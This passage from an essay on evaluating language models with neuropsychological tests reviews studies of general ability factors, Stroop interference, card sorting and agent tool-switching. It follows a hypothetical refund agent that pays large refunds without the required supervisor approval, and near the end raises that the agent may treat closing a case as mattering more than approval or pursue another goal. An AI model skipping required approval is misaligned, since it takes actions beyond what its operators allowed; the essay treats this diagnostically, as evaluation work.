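Replication makes the pattern more believable. Roca, Duncan and their collaborators have reported similar results in Parkinson's disease, frontotemporal dementia and bipolar disorder. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 patients with 42 controls. The patients did worse on card sorting, fluency and trail making, but none of these differences remained significant after adjustment for fluid intelligence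 (p = 0.19, 0.38 and 0.06). Their difficulty in recognising social blunders remained. When Goitia and colleagues adjusted for fatigue instead, all the differences stayed significant, so not just any covariate would have removed them.

The multiple sclerosis study found no clear multitasking deficit to explain. On the Hotel Task, patients departed from the ideal by 466 seconds and controls by 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The healthy controls in the schizophrenia study averaged 289 seconds, so healthy people's scores evidently vary a good deal between samples.

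### Frontal patients whose deficits remained

A London group that included Shallice got a different result for verbal fluency. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) tested 39 frontal patients and 46 healthy people in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*. The patients produced 31 words across three starting letters, and the controls produced 50. The patients also took longer on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (154 seconds for 23 patients, 125 for 33 controls). Both deficits remained after adjustment for fluid intelligence (p < 0.001 for fluency and p = 0.02 for Stroop).

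The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Chan's patients were only 0.46 standard deviations below the controls on fluid intelligence, but 1.30 below on fluency. Even if the two scores had correlated perfectly, adjusting for fluid intelligence could have removed no more than 0.46 of the 1.30. The schizophrenia patients had a much larger gap in general ability, which could account for most of their fluency deficit. So it could be that fluency depends on general ability in the same way in both studies, and that Chan's patients have an additional problem.

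That problem may not be one of control. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe produced fewer words than those with damage to the right (27 against 38), although their fluid intelligence scores were similar. In most people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and the frontal patients as a group were also worse than controls at naming pictures. The Stroop score has a similar weakness, because it was the total time for naming 112 colours and anything that slowed naming would have raised it.

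Researchers also disagree about which brain regions fluid intelligence tests depend on. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, link the loss of fluid intelligence to damage in particular frontal and parietal regions, as Duncan's theory predicts. Cipolotti and colleagues tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on pattern puzzles and found impairment only in the 146 patients with frontal damage, chiefly those with damage on the right. Damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference to the scores, although only 23 of the patients with brain scans had no such damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites another study that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a similar puzzle test, and describes the extent to which fluid intelligence explains frontal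 patients' executive deficits as controversial. If pattern puzzles mainly detect damage to the right frontal lobe, they are not a neutral enough measure of general ability for the regression.

### Adjusting for an ability that the damage lowered

A covariate is easiest to interpret when the damage could not have changed it, as with age. But an injury could change fluid intelligence measured afterward. If a card-sorting deficit disappears after adjusting for fluid intelligence, the damage may have lowered general ability, which made card sorting harder, or it may have impaired control, which made both card sorting and the pattern puzzles used to measure fluid intelligence harder.

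In an extreme case, the adjustment can completely hide a specific failure of control. Suppose an injury lowers control by one standard deviation and affects nothing else, and that scores on card sorting and pattern puzzles both depend entirely on control. Patients fall by one standard deviation on each test, and the two scores correlate perfectly within each group. The regression gives b₂ = 0, so a researcher would report that general ability fully explained the card-sorting deficit, even though the injury affected only control. If the researcher swapped the tests, card-sorting scores would fully account for the puzzle deficit.

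A deficit that remains after adjusting for general ability is therefore more informative than one that disappears, at least when the ability test is reliable. If the test's puzzles require some control, the deficit remains even though the regression has removed part of the control deficit. If the test is unreliable, the remaining deficit may reflect a difference in general ability that the regression failed to remove.

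Matching on current ability also pairs people with different histories, such as a patient whose fluid intelligence fell from high to average and someone who has always been average. The patient may still have a large vocabulary and well-practised strategies from before the injury, which can raise the score on a fluency test and hide a deficit.

Researchers can estimate a patient's ability before the injury by having them read aloud words with irregular pronunciation or stress, because this knowledge usually survives brain damage. Adjusting the control score for that estimate shows how far it has fallen in total, while adjusting for current fluid intelligence shows how much of the fall goes beyond what the control and fluid intelligence tests share. In the schizophrenia and multiple sclerosis studies, the patients and the comparison groups had similar estimated ability before illness, so the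 unadjusted differences in their control scores are reasonable estimates of the total fall.

The engineer with the refund agent may be able to test the old version directly instead of estimating its earlier ability from word reading. The engineer can also choose ability questions that need little control, such as a short prompt containing one refund and the rule that applies to it. If the agent does as well as before on many such questions but worse in long conversations, the decline probably isn't due to a loss of the abilities those questions test.

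### A general factor across language models

The regression needs a measure of general ability, and for language models the obvious candidate is a combination of benchmark scores. Researchers take a table of models and benchmarks, put each benchmark on a common scale, and fit an equation such as

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ × gᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the general factor for model i, and λⱼ is the loading of benchmark j, or how strongly scores on it follow the factor. The remainder uᵢⱼ combines measurement error with whatever is specific to the benchmark. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, and a benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains.

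David Ilić and Gilles Gignac gave an early account in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In the subtitle, they asked whether such interrelated capabilities indicate general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned to do. The same question applies to people's scores, but it is more pressing for models because developers can train them on material much like the tests.

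*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Only one factor accounted for more variance than factors from random data would, and it explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

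One of the ten, τ-Bench, simulates customer service work similar to the refund agent's. Its loading on the general factor was 0.82, so that factor accounts for 67% of the variance in models' scores on it. The other 33% may include differences in control, but also measurement error and skills specific to customer service. The one-factor model predicts a correlation of about 0.77 between scores on the science questions and scores on τ-Bench.

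Haznitrama and colleagues take the result as strong evidence of a general capability factor and as a sign that current benchmarks overlap. But the single factor may arise because newer models usually have better training data, more computing power and more practice at many kinds of task. Abilities that improved over the same period will correlate across models even if each improved for a separate reason.

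### What NeuroCognition adds to the general factor

Haznitrama and colleagues also built NeuroCognition, a benchmark with three tests adapted from neuropsychology. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten. They left the three tests out of the factor analysis.

One test consists of pattern puzzles, 140 in pictures and 200 in strings of letters, digits and symbols. Another is a spatial search in which the model opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time it finds the token, another appears in a box that has not yet held one. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors. The model sees a record of its earlier moves, so it must update and use that information but need not remember it.

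The third test is card sorting. A model completes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row, and its score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses it needed. Even a perfect strategy usually wastes a guess or two on finding the rule. Haznitrama and colleagues also measure two kinds of error:

- Perseverative response: among turns on which feedback has already ruled out at least one rule, the share on which the model uses such a rule.
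- Failure to maintain set: after the model has given three correct answers in a row, the share of its remaining answers under that rule that are wrong.

These measures can distinguish between models with similarly poor overall scores. The results below are for four of the models on the hard text version, which adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

| Model | Guesses needed for the first rule | Rules completed, out of 8 | Perseverative response | Failure to maintain set |
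|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM 4.5V | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GLM 4.6V | 63.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.7 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

GLM 4.5V found the first rule as quickly as GPT-5 and never strayed from a rule it had found, but it kept using rules that feedback had excluded. Its successor, GLM 4.6V, perseverated less and lost rules more often. Together, the two models are weak evidence of a double dissociation between perseveration and failure to maintain a rule. GLM 4.6V seldom found a rule, so its score for losing rules comes from few turns, and it varied greatly between runs. GLM 4.5V is the better example of a specific weakness. On the easy version, with three possible rules, it completed every rule and its perseveration rate was only 0.02.

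Haznitrama and colleagues divide errors into grounding failures, in which a model misreads the material or the instructions, and cognitive failures, in which the ability being tested fails. In the spatial search, naming a box that does not exist or giving an unreadable answer counts as a grounding failure. Reopening a box known to be empty, or one that has already held every token, counts as a failure to keep track of the task. On the hard version with pictures only, Claude Sonnet 4 named nonexistent boxes on 83 of its 144 guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did so, but it made about 44 tracking errors in 97 guesses. A single score would show that both models had difficulty, but not that they made such different kinds of errors.

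The division is imperfect because a model that misreads the position of one box may name another real box, which counts as a tracking error. This matters for the paper's larger claim that people struggle to remember the state of the task while models struggle to use information they already have. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the hard picture version, 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, and 1.00 with text alone. If GPT-5 had a general difficulty updating information, it should have struggled with the text too, so much of its trouble was probably in reading the pictures.

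The human comparison is more convincing on the role of memory. Eleven young adults scored 0.90 on the spatial search without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. On card sorting, a record raised their average only from 0.78 to 0.84, because they still had to infer the hidden rule. GPT-5 scored 0.82 on the hard text version of card sorting, about the same as people who had the record. Nine people took the text puzzles and got only 43% of the multiple-choice items right. These samples are too small to set norms for healthy performance, but they show whether a task is easy for people.

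Haznitrama and colleagues also tested whether notes and hints would help the models. With automatic notes restating recent choices and feedback, the improvement on the hard picture version of card sorting fell just short of significance (p = 0.052), and there was no significant average effect on the spatial search. Hints about possible patterns did not significantly improve the puzzle scores, which suggests the models' difficulty was not simply a failure to think of the right kind of pattern.

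The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (the ten in the factor analysis and one that uses images). Haznitrama and colleagues also argue that their tests measure abilities beyond the general factor, partly because picture puzzles correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. But ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, and the one around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68 if all ten models contributed to it.

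Some individual scores are clearer evidence against a single ability. Qwen3-VL solved 69 of the 140 picture puzzles and GPT-5 solved 39. On the easy text version of card sorting, GPT-5 scored 0.85 and Qwen3-VL scored 0.23. Each model beat the other by a wide margin on one test, and a difference in general ability alone could not produce both results. The comparison doesn't show that the other difference between the models is in control, since Qwen3-VL may just be better at reading this kind of picture.

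### Whether control tests belong together

If models had a separate executive ability, their scores on different tests of control should correlate more with each other than with their scores on tests of memory or social reasoning. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 13 tasks to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It sorted the tasks into five groups by research tradition: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning, and metacognition.

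The strongest shared dimension accounted for 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, the strongest dimension still accounted for 27%. A weaker second dimension changed considerably when they resampled the models. The 39% is well below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found on standard benchmarks, but the two analyses used different models, tests and statistical methods. A sample with a wider spread from weak to strong models also tends to produce a stronger general factor.

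The five task groups improved predictions very little. Hou and colleagues predicted each task's score in an unfamiliar family of models from the strongest dimension of the other tasks, then added the model's scores on tasks from the same group as predictors. Adding them reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to +6%. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well.

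A weak test could also have produced this result, so Hou and colleagues simulated models whose abilities grouped together about as strongly as people's do. In 97 of 100 simulations, the intended grouping was among the best 5% of possible groupings, so the test could usually detect grouping of that strength. However, the measured difference between models and people was too uncertain to establish that models' abilities are less strongly grouped. The finding is also limited to these text versions of the tasks, and other tests might reveal a common control ability.

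CogBattery also controls for ability more directly, by looking only at models that pass a minimum standard on the same task. In its text version of the Stroop test, a model must name a colour label and ignore a word. When label and word conflicted, average accuracy fell from 93% to 56% in models, but only from 98% to 93% in people. The models' larger drop remained among the 51 that met the standard, which was to beat chance when there was no conflict. Meeting it is weak evidence of ability, though, because a model that reads the word instead of the label also answers correctly when the two agree.

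Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra interference was only 4 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. As in Roca's patients, the apparent control problem was much smaller where general ability was probably higher. Larger models may have better control, or may understand the task more easily, and comparing models by size alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

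A poor Stroop score would therefore be weak evidence that the refund agent will break the approval rule. The engineer needs evidence that this test predicts this failure, beyond the fact that both are labeled "cognitive control."

### From differences between models to a change in one agent

Factor analysis of people usually uses individuals who developed more or less separately. But many language models are versions of one another, and models from different companies may learn from the same web pages or from each other's outputs. If 156 models came in families of five whose members' scores correlated at 0.8, they would carry about as much information about an average as 37 independent models. Hou and colleagues partly address this by resampling whole families and testing predictions on families they left out. Neither method removes similarities between families trained on the same data.

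Even if the models were independent, a general factor would describe only how they differ from one another. Two abilities can rise together across individuals but move in opposite directions within one individual. The fastest typists often make the fewest mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. Similarly, models that recall instructions well may also follow them well, even if an update to one agent improves its recall and makes it worse at following them.

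Many changes to an agent don't alter the model. For example, the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning would not have changed the model's score on an ordinary benchmark. An engineer who used that score as the covariate would have found a large residual on tests of holding a goal. The agent would indeed have performed worse on those tests than the score predicted, but the cause would not have been in the model.

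A regression across models can still help an engineer choose a model. If a model follows instructions worse than others with similar general scores, it may have a long-standing weakness in that skill. To explain a change in a deployed agent, the engineer needs to know how a general loss of capability affects that agent, and could find out by deliberately weakening the old version, for instance by limiting how much it can reason.

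Suppose such a limit lowers the agent's log-odds of success by 0.5 on short refund questions and by 0.8 in long conversations. After the update, the log-odds have fallen by 0.5 on short questions and by 2.0 in long conversations. A general loss would explain 0.8 of the fall in long conversations, leaving 1.2 unexplained. Another kind of weakening might give a different ratio, so the engineer should also try a smaller model from the same family, or lower-precision arithmetic. If none of these methods lowers the log-odds in long conversations by more than about 1.0 when it lowers them by 0.5 on short questions, a general loss is a poor explanation for the fall of 2.0.

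## Tests of single control functions

Weakening the old version of an agent can show that the agent's decline goes beyond a general loss of capability, but not which control process has failed. Psychologists test inhibition, working memory and set-shifting separately, and researchers have adapted many of these tests for language models. Each test needs a control condition that differs only in not requiring the function being tested. The refund conversation with the late rule was such a condition for holding a goal, and a test of inhibition needs a version with no habit to suppress.

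### Naming colours instead of reading words

In the Stroop test, a person who sees the word RED in blue ink has to say "blue" and suppress the habit of reading. *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict* describes the usual design, which also includes words that match their ink and neutral items such as strings of letters. People are typically slowest on mismatched words and fastest on matching ones. Neutral items are a better control condition than matching words, because reading a matching word also gives the right answer.

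Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Each model received an image of one to forty items and had to either read the words or name their colours. The items were matching colour words, mismatched colour words, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, or strings of Xs.

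The models did well on short lists of mismatched words and very badly on long ones. The journal's press release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 91% with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words fell almost to zero. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude with 40 words, which probably come from the mixed lists. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, adds that the models still read words almost perfectly and named the colours of matching words very well.

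A model that guessed colours at random would sometimes be right, so a score near zero suggests a systematic error. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words, which is the error expected from a failure of inhibition.

The models might instead have failed because forty coloured words in one picture were hard to make out, or because they lost track of which colour belonged to which position. Either problem should also have caused errors on the strings of Xs. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that these strings had the same number of letters as the colour words, and that the models named their colours without error. A subtler visual explanation is still possible, because a readable word may change how the model encodes the word's colour. The colour information would then already be weak before the instruction to name it could have any effect.

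The way models write lists may also contribute. Each answer depends partly on earlier ones, so after a model reads a few words instead of naming their colours, its list looks like a copy of the words in the image, and the most likely continuation is the next word. This could explain why mixed lists were harder, since the correct answers for matching words also look like copying. Researchers could test this by showing the same forty-word image but asking for only one colour per request.

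GPT-4o behaved more like a person when it saw one item at a time. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models* (Zhang, Qiu and Zhao), mismatched words slowed its answers by 89 milliseconds on average, compared with 52 for people. Response times from a remote server are a rough measure, but the model's answer probabilities also showed more uncertainty on mismatched words. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a go/no-go task, which requires a response to some items and no response to others. People often respond when they shouldn't, but GPT-4o made no mistakes. This may not be evidence of good inhibition, because people fail when frequent responding builds up a habit, and the model may never have formed one.

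EurekAlert! also reproduces a conversation from 10 January 2025 in which the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten mismatched words without any instructions. The model recognised the Stroop test and gave a colour for each word, but only 7 of the 10 were right. This resembles the behaviour of the patients who could explain a signal and still ignored it. But the researchers hadn't asked the model to name the colours, and with only ten items, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, if the items were independent.

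All these models are old. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) posted an abstract of the study in *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025, so the original tests date from then or earlier. EurekAlert! reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which developers have since replaced as well. The size of the effect therefore needs to be measured again in current models, especially since the larger models in CogBattery showed little interference on a text version of the test.

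According to the published abstract, transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, are fundamentally limited in resolving conflict over long contexts. Patel was more cautious when he spoke to Dolan: "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He expects that more training data could let models handle longer lists, but he would regard this as a task-specific skill rather than general control. Scores from a few models can establish that the failure occurs, but attributing it to the architecture would require evidence that it persists across different kinds of training.

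Some of the models solved the task perfectly when they ran code. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision so as not to read the words. For an engineer, running code is a legitimate part of what an agent can do. But success with code is weak evidence about why the model failed without it, because a program can read the pixel colours directly, without using the model's vision.

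### Strong memory and weak control

People with good working memory tend to do better on other tests of control. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this is also true of language models. It tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and varied the wording of the prompts. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, with approximate figures for people.

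| Test | What it requires | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% (typical limit 7 digits) |
| Backward digit span | Reversing 15 digits | 0–83% | 0% (typical limit 5 digits) |
| Operation span | Remembering numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | Remembering words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | Deciding whether a symbol matches the one three turns earlier | 67–85% | 75% |
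| Flanker, conflicting letters | Responding to the middle letter and ignoring the others | about 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting | Finding a hidden rule and noticing when it changes | 12–32% | 77% |

The models' advantage over people was greatest when they only had to repeat the digits they had read. This is to be expected, because the digits stay in the model's context, while a person sees or hears them once. The models had more difficulty with tasks that require changing or updating the information. On the 2-back version of the updating task, none of the six models reached the human score of 91%.

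De Langis and colleagues found no human-like link between working memory and the other control functions, but six models are too few to show that the link is absent. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and correlations between such tests in people are usually moderate. The low scores on the flanker and card-sorting tests are more informative, but both have other possible explanations.

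The flanker test presents a string of letters, such as B B C B B. A person gives one response if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. All the letters call for the same response in matching strings, while the outer letters call for the wrong one in conflicting strings. Llama 3.1 8B was correct on 94% of matching strings and 47% of conflicting ones.

An earlier study by the same group, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the models may have trouble with the concept of the centre. Matching strings can't rule this out, because a model that picks the wrong letter still gives the right response. The scores on conflicting strings also don't fit a simple failure of inhibition. If the outer letters had determined every response, accuracy would have been near zero, but it was close to the 50% expected from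 guessing. A better control condition would surround the middle letter with letters that have no assigned response, such as H H C H H. High accuracy on those strings would indicate that a model can find the centre.

Written reasoning greatly improved the flanker scores. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning answered 91% of conflicting strings correctly. Reasoning raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64% to 98.5%. The models may have become better at ignoring the outer letters, or may have used the extra text to work out which letter was in the middle. One reasoning trace included the question of whether "middle" meant the exact centre or the third letter, which suggests that finding the middle letter was at least part of the problem.

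Reasoning helped much less with card sorting. The models sorted 102 cards, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. With instructions similar to those for people, the reasoning version of Llama sorted only 14% correctly, compared with 31% for the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B, which also reasons, scored 47% to Qwen2-7B's 30%, but it belongs to a newer generation and may have improved for other reasons. Many reasoning traces reached the 30,000-token limit without an answer. These are small models, and GPT-5 reached the human range on NeuroCognition's text version of card sorting.

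A low card-sorting score doesn't by itself indicate a failure of set-shifting. A model that knew the three possible rules but chose among them at random would be right about a third of the time, and five of the six original models scored between 30% and 32%. These models may never have learned a rule, which is how De Langis and colleagues explain why they made few perseverative errors. Only 2% to 9% of responses were perseverative errors, while at least 60% were other errors.

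In the group's 2025 study, however, perseverative errors made up 31% to 50% of responses. Both studies used the same six models and the same schedule of 102 cards, and accuracy was low in both. The 2025 results suggest that the models couldn't stop using a rule, while the other results suggest that they couldn't find one. Details of the set-up or scoring seem to have determined which kind of error appeared, so a diagnosis based on the type of error needs to hold up across several versions of the test.

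### When a tool silently stops working

The refund agent's usual order-lookup tool may stop working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to test agents in this kind of situation. The main experiment used Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

On each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent gathers some supporting facts, finds a free time and drafts a message. To find the time, it can choose among fifteen lookup tools in three groups of five (A, B and C). All fifteen take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, and only their names and descriptions differ. Only one group works at a time. Tools in the other two return a bare failure message, and the agent gets no warning when the working group changes.

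Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches. In the first, A works again. In the second, C works for the first time. In the third, B keeps working, as a control with no shift. After 25 more turns, the control branch ends, and the other two each split into three again and continue to turn 90. Ye runs this tree 16 times for each model.

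The branches share the same history until they divide, so if an agent does worse when C replaces B than when B continues, the length of the conversation can't be the reason. Few tests of agents have such a good control condition.

Ye measures set-shifting by the share of the agent's lookup calls that go to the working group. For each period after the first change, this share is s, and the overall score is the product

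Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where K is the number of periods. An agent that calls only working tools scores 1. An agent that calls one tool from each group on every turn has a share of one third in each period, so it scores 1/9 after two periods and 1/27 after three, even though it always calls a working tool.

Because of this, Ye also classifies each turn by the groups the agent called: only the working group (R₁), the working group and one other (R₂), all three groups (R₃), or only groups that don't work (R*). A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the required supporting tools, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the message without permission. The table shows the results for turns 41 to 65. The last three columns are for the branch where C replaces B.

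| Model | Turns completed, B continues | Turns completed, C replaces B | Φ | Turns with no working group (R*) | Turns with all three groups (R₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 13% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 34% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.06 | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.15 | 57% | 15% |

Every model completed fewer turns after the change, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by only 11 percentage points, while the others' fell by 28 to 41. On Φ, DeepSeek did much better than GPT-5.5. The two measures give different results because GPT-5.5 usually found the working group but kept calling the others as well. It did this even when nothing had changed, and its Φ in the control branch was only 0.28. Its low Φ after the change therefore mostly reflects how widely it spreads its calls, and much less any difficulty in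 changing course. It did have some difficulty, though, completing only 69% of turns when C first became available later, after a return to A.

Ye checked several other explanations. To test whether the bare failure messages gave the agents too little information, Ye used a message in some runs stating that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Φ barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.34 to 0.36 for DeepSeek, although these runs were few. To test whether the harness caused the behaviour, Ye ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo four times each in a different one and found much the same patterns. To test whether GPT-5.5 avoided group C because of its descriptions, Ye changed which group played which role, and the newly introduced group still received the smallest share of calls.

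One published example suggests another explanation. After the change to group C, DeepSeek tried two lookup tools from group A, saw that both had failed, and proposed 1:30 on Tuesday, a time it took from a supporting tool that compares time zones. In another run, given the same request, it found the working group and proposed the same time. Ye's scoring counts only the second run as a success, but DeepSeek may have stopped searching in the first because it already had a usable answer. In a fairer test of set-shifting, only the working group could provide the time.

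### Clinging to an old tool or never settling on one

In decision-making research, exploitation means using the best option found so far, and exploration means trying others in case they are better. After a tool fails, an agent should explore until it finds one that works and then exploit it. It can fail by staying with the broken tool or by continuing to try alternatives after finding one that works. Both failures lower Φ but need different remedies.

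The route classes help separate these errors if the evaluator also considers when they occur. Calling all three groups is sensible on the first turn after a change, because the agent needs to find the working one. If it still calls all three 20 turns later, it is exploring more than this test requires. Turns that use only broken groups are harder to interpret, because the agent may be sticking with an old choice or searching in the wrong places.

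Ye calls a return to the previous group perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group before the group stopped working, meaning that at least 80% of the agent's lookup calls in turns 36 to 40 went to group B. DeepSeek met this criterion in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. After C replaced B in those runs, the agents' wrong calls almost always went to B. This is good evidence of perseveration, because the agents had shown that they could find and use a working group and then failed to leave it when it stopped working.

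MiMo met the criterion in only 2 of 16 runs. It usually failed because it never settled on B, so it had no single routine to abandon. In one run, it had been calling two tools from group A and one from group B on each turn. When both groups failed, it made five calls to A, three to B, and none to C. It responded to the failures but tried only familiar tools.

GPT-5.5 also met the criterion in only two runs, but for a different reason. It normally used B along with other groups, so it had less to unlearn when B failed. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six runs, behaved similarly after the change to C and completed 99% of turns. When A later started working again, Claude sent 97% of its lookup calls to A.

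Spreading calls across tools may be a strategy that suits the situation. In two other sets of tasks, Ye described the tool groups either as parts of a single service that each provide different information or as competing providers of the same information. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on average under the first description and only 1.15 under the second. It could evidently refrain from calling extra tools, so its usual habit of calling many is weak evidence of a failure of inhibition.

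Whether such breadth is harmful depends on the tools. If the refund agent looked up an order in three databases, the retailer would pay for unnecessary calls, but the agent could still find the order if one database failed. If it tried three payment tools, it might refund the customer three times. An evaluator should therefore report completed tasks and unnecessary calls separately, as Ye also recommends.

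### What a cue can reveal

A cue is a hint that helps someone use an ability without supplying the ability. In a clinical memory test, a patient who can't recall the word "trout" but remembers it after hearing that it was a fish probably had the word stored. Similarly, an evaluator can give a failing agent a prompt and see whether it recovers.

Ye tried this by telling the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, to switch to a different tool group as soon as a tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups within a turn. In the table, Φ is each model's average score, and the last two columns show how often the model missed the working group after a shift to one that had never worked.

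| Model | Φ without prompt | Φ with prompt | Missed the new group, without prompt | Missed the new group, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's set-shifting improved less than its large gain in Φ suggests. Φ penalises mixing groups, and the prompt told the agents not to mix them, so a model could raise its score considerably just by obeying that instruction. The last two columns are stronger evidence of better set-shifting, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek stopped missing the working group altogether, even though using fewer groups would, if anything, make an agent more likely to miss it.

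The recovery shows that both models could recognise a failed call, choose a tool from another group and remember which one had worked. They had these abilities without the prompt but didn't always use them. DeepSeek had often settled on one group and then perseverated, which comes close to the definition of an executive failure given that it had these abilities. But the prompt supplied the strategy, and DeepSeek may have been unable to devise one itself.

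When a model doesn't recover, the cause is unclear. MiMo and Gemini may have lacked an ability that the strategy requires, or they may have ignored the prompt, misinterpreted it or lost track of it during the conversation. The prompt could also have addressed the wrong problem. Telling an agent to switch groups after a failure only helps if it can identify which tools belong to which group. De Langis and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they explained the card-sorting strategy to their models. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 31% to 50%, still far below healthy adults, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31% to 28%.

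The two models that responded to Ye's prompt scored 56 and 44 on a general index of capability, while the other two scored 37 and 36. Ye suggests that more capable models respond better to such prompts. This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. If capability had no influence, the two that responded would still be the two most capable a sixth of the time. The models also come from four different companies and differ in many other ways.

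A prompt that helps on a test can also do harm in practice. In Ye's experiment, a single failure always meant that the whole group had stopped working. Real tools sometimes fail once and then recover, so an agent that switched after every failure might abandon its best tool because of a brief network fault.

An engineer who cues the agent with a prompt should also test that prompt in the control condition, where no tool has changed. If it helps just as much there, it isn't working by improving set-shifting. The engineer should also try an irrelevant prompt of similar length, because any new text near the end of a long conversation might change the agent's behaviour.

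Cues are most informative when the first one gives very little help. For the refund agent, the engineer could start with a reminder before each payment to check whether any conditions apply, without mentioning approval or $200. If the agent then asks a supervisor before paying $350, it must have kept the rule in a usable form, and the failure was in applying it at the right moment. If it recovers only when the reminder repeats the full rule, it may have had trouble finding the rule among the earlier messages. If even the full rule doesn't help, the engineer should check whether the agent has the right amount, whether the reminder reaches the model, and whether the agent behaves as though closing the case matters more than getting approval.

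## Whether the agent used the abilities and beliefs it had

A reminder that restores correct behaviour shows that the agent had an ability it wasn't using, but not how much of the failure the unused ability explains. An engineer can estimate that by testing each part of a task separately, predicting from the results how well the agent should do on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with its actual performance. If the agent does worse than predicted, it may have left some of its ability unused, held false beliefs about its situation, or been working towards another goal.

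### Predicting a whole task from its parts

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

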